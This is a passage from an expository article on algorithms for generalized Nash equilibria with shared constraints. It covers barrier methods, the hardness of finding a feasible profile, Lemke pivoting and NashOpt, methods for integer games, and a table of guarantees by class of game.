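The logarithm tends to minus infinity at the boundary, which pushes the players back into the allowed region. Every player has the same barrier, so $\Phi$ plus the barrier is a potential for the modified game, and the players' separate updates amount to gradient ascent on it. A player needs to know the slopes of her own payoff and the values and slopes of the constraints, but not the others' strategies.

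With $m$ players and slopes bounded by $L$, the step size $\gamma$ is at most the smallest margin $c_j(x) - \alpha_j$ divided by $2mL^2$, so steps shrink near the boundary and none can use up the whole margin. A second bound on $\gamma$ ensures that the potential rises. All profiles along the way satisfy the constraints, which matters if a violation would make robots collide.

For the two tenants with $\eta = 0.01$, the barrier method converges to about $(0.495,\ 0.495)$. The term $\eta/(c_j(x) - \alpha_j)$ acts as a shadow price shared by all players, so the method again selects $(1/2,1/2)$ as $\eta$ falls.

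With $\eta = \varepsilon$, at least one of the first $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ profiles is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. The theorem requires that payoffs and constraints be smooth and that, near the boundary, there be directions in which the constraint values rise at some minimum rate. A comparable method for games without coupled constraints needs $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ steps. The extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ comes from the small steps near the boundary.

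Jordan and Kamgarpour simulate two games. In the first, two players contribute to a common task under the limit $x_1x_2 \le 0.15$. The allowed region is not convex, since it contains $(1, 0.15)$ and $(0.15, 1)$ but not the point halfway between them. The players converge to an approximate equilibrium near the boundary. In the second, five players send traffic through a network in which two links have capacities of 2.7 and 7. Each player starts with a flow of $1/2$. The largest gain any player could make by deviating falls to zero, and the flows never exceed either capacity. The constraints in this game are linear, so only the first simulation tests the method on a non-convex region.

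### Finding an allowed profile

The barrier method must start from a profile that satisfies every constraint strictly. If the allowed region is convex and not too small, the ellipsoid method can find such a profile. Otherwise, finding one can be NP-hard, even with two players and constraints that are linear in each player's strategy. Jordan and Kamgarpour credit this result to a 1986 paper by Witsenhausen.

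A graph problem shows why. A cut divides the nodes of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. It is NP-complete to decide whether a graph has a cut of size at least $k$. Let two players each assign a number in $[0,1]$ to every node $v$, calling them $x_v$ and $y_v$, under the shared constraint

$$\sum_{\text{edges } vw} (x_v - x_w)(y_v - y_w) \ge k.$$

If a cut of size $k$ exists, both players can assign 1 to one group and 0 to the other, and the sum is $k$. Conversely, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the larger of $\sum (x_v-x_w)^2$ and $\sum (y_v-y_w)^2$. Both are convex, so each reaches its maximum at a point where all numbers are 0 or 1, and its value there is the number of edges in a cut. An allowed profile therefore exists exactly when the graph has a cut of size at least $k$. Replacing $k$ by $k - 1/2$ gives the same result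 for profiles that satisfy the constraint strictly.

Theorems for non-convex regions guarantee an equilibrium only if some profile is allowed, and establishing that one is can be the hard part. No method for finding an equilibrium can avoid this difficulty, because every equilibrium is an allowed profile.

### Quadratic payoffs and linear constraints

If payoffs are quadratic and constraints linear, each player's first-order conditions consist of linear equations and inequalities, plus the rule that a shadow price must be zero unless its constraint binds. Lemke's 1965 pivoting method solves many such systems exactly.

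The method introduces a temporary number $z$ that relaxes the conditions. For the tenants, let $z$ lower player 1's slope by $z$ and player 2's by $2z$, and raise the capacity of the line to $1 + z$. (The amounts differ to avoid ties.) At $z = 2$ neither tenant wants to use the line, so $(0,0)$ is a solution. The method then follows the solution as $z$ changes:

| $z$ | Solution | What happens next |
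|---|---|---|
| 2 | $(0,\ 0)$ | Player 1 starts to use the line |
| 1 | $(0.5,\ 0)$ | Player 2 starts to use it too |
| 0.4 | $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ | The line is full, and the shadow price starts to rise from 0 |
| 0 | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | The original conditions hold, with a shadow price of 1 |

The solution moves along a straight line between two rows, so each row requires only one exchange of variables in a system of linear equations. If the game is monotone and has a variational equilibrium, the method finds one after finitely many exchanges, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. The number of exchanges can be exponential, as with the related Lemke-Howson method.

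Bemporad's NashOpt software instead uses a 0-1 variable for each constraint to indicate whether it binds, and passes the conditions to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. This method has no polynomial time bound either, but it can list several equilibria. After finding one, it forbids that combination of binding constraints and solves again.

In a test with three players, six variables and four shared constraints, NashOpt found three equilibria in 5 to 10 milliseconds each. In one of them, players 2 and 3 choose as they would without constraints, so player 1 alone must adjust to satisfy the shared constraints. She chooses about $(11.1, 2.8)$, although she would prefer $(0,0)$. At the variational equilibrium, which took 8 milliseconds to find, she chooses about $(0.36, 0.04)$, and the others also move away from their preferred choices. As the number of constraints grows to 300, the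 mixed-integer method slows down more than a method that adjusts shadow prices step by step.

For nonlinear games, NashOpt turns the first-order conditions into equations using the fact that $\sqrt{a^2+b^2} - a - b = 0$ exactly when $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative and at least one is zero. It then minimizes the sum of the squared errors in these equations. It found the same variational equilibrium in 230 milliseconds. If the game is not convex or the constraints are irregular, the method is only a heuristic, so Bemporad recommends checking afterwards that every player's strategy is a best response.

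Speed matters when software has to solve a new game at every time step. In a control problem with three players, NashOpt took 4 to 66 milliseconds per game. Solving a cooperative version of the problem, in which one optimizer chose all the moves, took 0.6 to 3 milliseconds.

### Non-convex and integer choices

When payoffs or strategy sets are not convex, first-order conditions may be useless for finding an equilibrium. Suppose a player must choose $y$ to be 0 or 1, a constraint written as $y(1-y) = 0$. The slope of the left-hand side, $1 - 2y$, is 1 or $-1$ at these points, so a suitable shadow price can cancel any slope of the payoff. Harwood and Papageorgiou show that in a game with such players, every allowed profile satisfies the first-order conditions.

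Their own method returns to Rosen's proof and measures how far a profile $x$ is from being a normalised equilibrium with equal weights:

$$D(x) = \max_{y \in C} \sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

$D(x)$ is never negative, because $y = x$ is allowed. If it is zero, $x$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium, and this holds without convexity. To minimize $D$, the method keeps a finite list of alternatives $y$ and repeats two steps:

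1. Find the allowed profile $x$ for which the largest sum over the alternatives in the list is smallest.
2. Find the best alternative to $x$ in all of $C$. If it brings no improvement, stop; otherwise add it to the list.

Step 1 gives a lower bound on the minimum of $D$, and step 2 gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is positive, the game has no normalised equilibrium, though it may still have other equilibria. Each step requires finding a global optimum of a problem that may be NP-hard, so the method is exact but does not run in polynomial time.

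Harwood and Papageorgiou tested the method on 600 random games in which 5 to 50 firms decide which of 10 or 20 markets to enter. Each firm has a budget, and shared constraints limit the total resources used in each market. The method found an equilibrium in every game, usually in one round and rarely in more than ten, even with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. All the numbers in these games are integers, so if $D$ is below the tolerance of 0.01, it must be zero.

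Harwood and Papageorgiou call this success somewhat surprising, because they know of no theorem that guarantees an equilibrium here. They suspect a link with work by Harks and Schwarz, who replace each player's strategy set by its convex hull. A payoff that is linear in a player's own choices has the same maximum over both sets. The convexified game may therefore have an equilibrium in whole numbers, which would also be an equilibrium of the original game.

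In general, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard when choices must be whole numbers. The earlier game based on a Boolean formula shows that this is NP-hard even if each player makes a single yes-or-no choice. It is harder still if strategies are long strings of zeros and ones, even with only two players and no coupled constraints.

To see this, let $\varphi(x,y)$ be a Boolean formula. Player 1 chooses a string $x$ and a bit $a$. Player 2 either passes or chooses a string $y$ and a bit $b$. If she passes, both get 0. If she plays and $\varphi(x,y)$ is false, she gets $-1$ and player 1 gets 0. If $\varphi(x,y)$ is true, both get 1 when $a = b$, while she gets 3 and player 1 gets 0 when $a \ne b$.

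No profile that makes $\varphi$ true is an equilibrium, because one of the players would gain by changing their bit. Player 2 must therefore pass in any equilibrium, and passing is her best response only if no $y$ makes $\varphi(x,y)$ true. So the game has an equilibrium exactly when there is an $x$ for which no $y$ makes $\varphi(x,y)$ true. Deciding whether such an $x$ exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class one level above NP. Even checking a proposed $x$ is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

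### Guarantees by class of game

In the table, "shared convex" means a jointly convex shared constraint. In every row except the last, payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy.

| Class of game | Guarantee | Solution found |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone or satisfying the Minty condition; shared convex | Time polynomial in the number of variables and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Approximate variational equilibrium |
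| Rosen's condition with known weights; shared convex | Same | Approximate normalised equilibrium for those weights |
| Quadratic payoffs; sum of squares at most 1 | Same, without monotonicity | Approximate variational equilibrium |
| Strongly monotone; nonlinear shared convex | Squared distance $O(1/t^{2/3})$ or $O(1/t)$ after $t$ steps | Variational equilibrium, in the limit |
| Monotone with random payoffs; shared convex | $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ samples | Approximate variational equilibrium |
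| Potential game; shared constraints concave in each player's strategy; strictly feasible start | $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ steps | $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium |
| Monotone with quadratic payoffs; linear shared constraints | Finitely many pivots, possibly exponentially many | Exact variational equilibrium |
| Non-convex or integer choices; shared constraint | Convergence if one can solve each global optimization problem; no polynomial bound | Normalised equilibrium, if one exists |
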